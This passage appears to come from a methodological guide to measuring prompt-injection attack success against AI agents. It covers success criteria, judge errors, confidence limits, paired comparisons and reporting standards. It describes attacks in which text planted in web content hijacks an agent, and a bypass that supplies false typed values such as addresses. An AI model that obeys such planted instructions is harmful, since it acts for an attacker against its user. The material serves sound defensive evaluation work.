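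*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the intermediate criterion as a precaution, while *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports results under both criteria. For an agent based on OpenAI's o1, the attack success rate was 85.7% under the intermediate criterion and 16.7% under the other. If one paper reported the first rate and another paper the second, a reader would see a fivefold difference even though the agent was equally secure in both.

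WASP also had a validity problem. In one of its tasks, the user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on a GitLab issue, and the planted text is in the issue's description. The agent can do this without reading the description, so the attack may fail only because the agent never sees it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) fixes this by making the choice of comment depend on the description.

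### Safe because it cannot finish the job

The published version of *WASP* describes the gap between starting and finishing as "security by incompetence". Command R+'s low ASR on AgentDojo probably had a similar cause. This invented example separates the two steps:

| | Weak agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the attacker's task | 60% | 30% |
| Finishes it, once started | 10% | 80% |
| End-to-end ASR | 6% | 24% |

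The capable agent resists twice as well, but its ASR is four times as high. Both rates are useful. Someone who deploys the weak agent today faces a 6% risk on these cases, but the protection that comes from the agent's weakness could disappear with the next model upgrade.

Even changing a single model's settings can change the attack success rate (ASR). *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a test of coding agents that control physical equipment, found that the overall ASR for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72.2% at low reasoning effort to 75.0% at medium and 94.3% at high. The agents never refused, so the increase probably reflects greater ability rather than greater willingness. Indirect injection succeeded at similar rates in all five settings tested (81.8% to 90.9%), which suggests that most of the increase came from other kinds of attack. A paper that names the model but not its effort setting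 omits a detail that can change the overall ASR by 22 percentage points.

Knowing why attacks failed helps to separate an agent's resistance from its incompetence. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) classified 149 failed attacks on a web agent called Agent-E. The agent refused in 111 of them. In the other 38, about a quarter of the total, it did not resist but ran out of time, got stuck on an unresponsive page or acted on the wrong page element.

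Timeouts can distort results for individual defences too. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which tests attacks on agents' memory, scored seven runs with timeouts as failed attacks. One of these was the only run out of 40 in which an undefended GPT-OSS-20B agent did not leak data. That run stopped after the agent recalled the planted text but before it sent anything. A slow defence would cause more timeouts and so gain much more from this scoring rule.

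Testers can check whether an agent is able to do the attacker's task by giving it that task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails, its failure to do the same task for an attacker is weak evidence that the defence works. Testers should run this check with each defence switched on, because a defence can make the agent less capable.

### How judge errors change the result

A judge, whether a person, a program or a language model, makes two kinds of error. It misses some successful attacks and reports some failed ones as successes. If α is the true ASR, then on average

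measured ASR = detection rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

Suppose that 2% of attacks truly succeed and the judge detects 90% of them, but it also reports a success in 3% of failed attacks. The measured ASR is

0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% ≈ 4.7%

Only 38% of the reported successes are real. The same judge affects high and low rates differently:

| True ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% |
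| 2% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0% | 3.0% |

When a defence cuts the true attack success rate (ASR) from 50% to 2%, a 25-fold reduction, the measured ASR falls only tenfold. A second defence that halves the remaining 2% would lower the measured ASR by less than one percentage point, and even a perfect defence would have a measured ASR of 3%.

A judge can also reverse the order of two systems if it makes different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures fit a judge that detects 76% of successes on the first system, with a false positive rate of 16%, and 90% on the second, with a false positive rate of 30%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

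Real judges disagree by even more. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave them 64% and 36%, reversing their order. Changing the judge could easily reverse the order of two defences too. If one defence makes Maria's assistant quote the stranger's instruction before refusing it, a judge may wrongly count the quotation as obedience.

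*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that, on the same chatbot responses, a purpose-built classifier reported too many successful attacks, while general language models acting as judges missed many. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 chatbot responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%, although the paper appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that one judge had already flagged, so the judges would probably do better on a random one. But an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, as one in the study did, also collects responses that a judge has flagged.

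### Correcting for the judge

Both papers suggest multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. In the example above, 4.7% × 38% gives 1.8%, close to the true 2%. The shortfall comes from successes the judge missed.

The method gives wrong results if testers measure precision on one system and apply it to another. On an undefended agent with a true ASR of 50%, the same judge has a precision of 97%, because real successes greatly outnumber false positives. Applying that 97% to the defended agent would only change 4.7% to 4.6%, leaving nearly all the error.

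Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that works from the judge's two error rates:

true ASR ≈ (measured ASR − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here the correction gives (4.74% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 2%. It remains valid when successes become rarer, if the judge's error rates stay the same. A defence may change those rates too, so people should still label a sample of outcomes for each defence.

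The correction's accuracy depends on the sample of human-labelled attacks behind it. If people check 100 failed attacks and find that the judge wrongly reported three as successes, the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even if every other number were exact, the true ASR could then be anywhere from zero to 4.6%. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty from the human labels in their interval. Under their variance formula, the best split for the error rates in this example is about 28 labelled failures for every labelled success, because at a low ASR nearly all the uncertainty comes from false positives.

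Tests of agents can avoid some of these problems by checking what the agent did instead of judging what it wrote, but the programs that do the checking also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that four of five benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly on strict matching, which can miss an attack that achieves its purpose in a slightly different form. Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods in the tampering benchmark with the disputed refund. Programs check the tool calls, and a language model answers a yes-or-no question only when the outcome is free text. The model is given only the relevant field, such as the body of an email, and is not told which agent produced it. It answers three times, and the majority answer is used.

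Checking only the agent's actions can also overrate a defence that blocks legitimate requests. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) matched every attacker goal in AgentDojo and WASP with a situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing, such as changing a password after a leak. The benchmarks can still count these actions as successful attacks, because the testers know the user did not ask for them. But a defence that bans all password changes would get a perfect score, so a comparison also needs permitted requests like BLINDSPOT's safe twins.

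### What zero failures proves

If no attack succeeds in n independent tries, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is the value of p for which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This shortcut is called the rule of three. Jamshidi and colleagues planned ten runs of GT-MCP with 172 attack turns each and reported no successful attacks. If all 1,720 turns were independent, the upper limit would be 3 ÷ 1,720, or about 0.17% per attack turn.

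Turns in the same run are probably not independent, however. A standard correction divides the number of turns by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of turns per run and ρ is the correlation between two turns in the same run. With ρ = 0.05, which sounds negligible, the design effect is 1 + 171 × 0.05 = 9.55. The 1,720 turns then carry as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.7%. With ρ = 0.2, it is about 6%.

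The correlation between the results of turns in the same run is unknown. It cannot be estimated from a test with no failures, because every turn has the same result. Run-by-run results for a weaker method would show whether failures cluster in a few runs, but Jamshidi and colleagues do not report them.

More runs may not help much. If all ten runs used the same 172 attacks, the repeats mostly measure how much the system's response to the same attack varies. For new attacks of the same kinds, the sample size is at most 172, which again gives a limit of about 1.7%. None of these limits covers an attacker who uses methods the test did not include.

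Many papers calculate confidence intervals using the central limit theorem, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the observed attack success rate and n is the number of test cases. If no attacks succeed, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly suggesting that the defence is perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. If the cases are independent, an exact binomial interval avoids the problem. If they come in related groups, the paper recommends a Bayesian model.

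Small tests are also poor at detecting differences between defences. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* used 40 runs per condition, which was enough for the very large effects it was designed to find, but it calculates that a test of this size has only a 21% chance of distinguishing a true ASR of 0% from one of 10%. If two defences both look secure after 40 runs, one may still be much worse than the other.

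### A fair comparison

If the developer tests A and B again, both defences should protect the same agent, with the same model version, reasoning effort, tools, memory and surrounding software (the harness). In Security Arena, changing the harness alone shifted the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 20 percentage points. The user tasks, attacker goals and attack families should also be the same and have the same weights, since AgentLAB's results show that a different mix can reverse a ranking.

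The attacker should start each test with the same model, the same level of knowledge about each defence, and the same number of messages that the agent has to answer. The attack texts should not be the same, because the attacker needs to adapt separately to each defence and to the undefended agent.

A search for attacks involves luck, so the developer should repeat it at least a few times for each case. The developer should also clear the attacker's memory between the tests of A and B.

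### Comparing case by case

Each case, meaning one user task combined with one attacker goal and one place for the planted text, should appear in both tests. The developer can then compare the defences case by case, even though the attacker used different words. In this invented result, 200 cases give A an ASR of 15% and B an ASR of 10%:

| | B held | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A held | 168 | 2 |
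| A failed | 12 | 18 |

Both defences held or both failed in 186 of the 200 cases, so those cases don't show which is better. B did better in 12 of the other 14. If the defences were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Pairing the results by case gives a difference of 5 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 8.6, so B is probably better. Treating the two tests as unrelated samples gives the same difference but a wider interval, from −1.5 to 11.5, which is compatible with no difference.

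This calculation is called McNemar's exact test. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) uses it to compare one layer of a defence with the full system. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis whenever two systems are tested on the same questions, because it reduces uncertainty without further test runs. The reduction is largest when the same cases are hard for both systems.

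Comparisons also need the right unit of analysis. A 500-turn episode counts as one observation, and running 200 cases five times does not produce 1,000 separate cases. Even different episodes can be related. AgentDojo's original 629 cases combine only 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, so one task that is easy to hijack can produce several successful attacks. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

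*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary access defences leave open, calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks. It draws 97 tasks at random from its set of 97, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Resampling individual tests would have made the intervals too narrow, because a single mistake in a defence's policy can affect every test of the same task. To compare two defences, testers can calculate the difference between their scores in each draw. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how models respond to manipulation in live conversations, uses the same draws for all its models so that they can be compared this way. It resamples 20 families of scenarios, and warns that the intervals are not guarantees about real use.

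Intervals calculated this way often show that a ranking is less certain than it looks. *Ajar* found a clear difference between the defences and a simple list of permitted tools, but the intervals of the four defences it ran with two models all overlapped. In *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, the intervals for simple defences often overlapped substantially with those for no defence. But overlap does not prove that two defences are equal. In the invented example, the intervals calculated separately for A and B, about 10–20% and 6–14%, overlap even though the paired comparison favours B.

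Comparing many defences also raises the risk of finding false differences. Ten defences make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% significance threshold would produce about two false differences on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, adjusts for the full number of pairs, including those that a paper might leave out.

### Do equal budgets favour unusual defences?

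Two defences given the same attack budget may not be tested equally thoroughly. If an attack program uses all 200 of its queries to improve wording, an out-of-band defence may look strong only because none of them tested whether permitted actions could be misused.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an attack that a standard test could miss. Some defences let the planning model receive only a certain type of value from untrusted content, such as a web address, so a planted instruction cannot get through as free text. An attacker can still supply a false address of the right type. Seip and colleagues wrote special test cases for this attack, which an attacker who only rephrased instructions might never have found.

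This objection limits what an equal-budget result means, but the result still shows how far a particular attacker gets with a given amount of effort, which matters to a developer whose likely attackers use the same tools. Testers can make the comparison fairer if, before they start counting queries, they tell the attacker how each defence works and let it choose among several kinds of attack, including ones that need only permitted actions. They can also extend the budget for any defence whose discovery curve is still rising, as long as they also report the results at the original limit.

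For some defences, testers can skip the search for attacks. *ceLLMate* (2025), which restricts what a browser agent may do, includes a case study with 12 scripts that carry out WASP's attacker goals for GitLab directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. Testers then don't need to equalise attack budgets, but the scripts would bypass a filter or a trained model, so they are useful only for comparing defences outside the model.

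The developer should therefore ask for each defence's ASR at a common budget and the highest ASR anyone has achieved against it with any method. If these two figures rank A and B differently, the common-budget ranking may not last, because an unusual method can become part of a standard attack program once somebody publishes it.

### What a report must state

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Success | The exact criterion, and how often the agent started and finished the attacker's task |
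| Goals | The attack families, with the number of cases and the weight of each |
| Attacker | Its model, its knowledge of the defence, what feedback it saw and how it adapted |
| Budget | The number of attempts, turns and queries, and whether the agent's memory was reset |
| Aggregation | Whether the ASR is per attempt, per turn or per case, with successes by attempt |
| Agent | The model version, reasoning effort, tools and surrounding software |
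| Controls | Results for the same attacker without the defence, and for the attacker's task as an ordinary request |
| Scoring | The judge's detection and false positive rates for each defence, and the treatment of timeouts |
| Utility | Ordinary tasks completed with and without the defence, and with and without an attack |
| Uncertainty | The number of independent episodes or tasks, and an interval for the paired difference |
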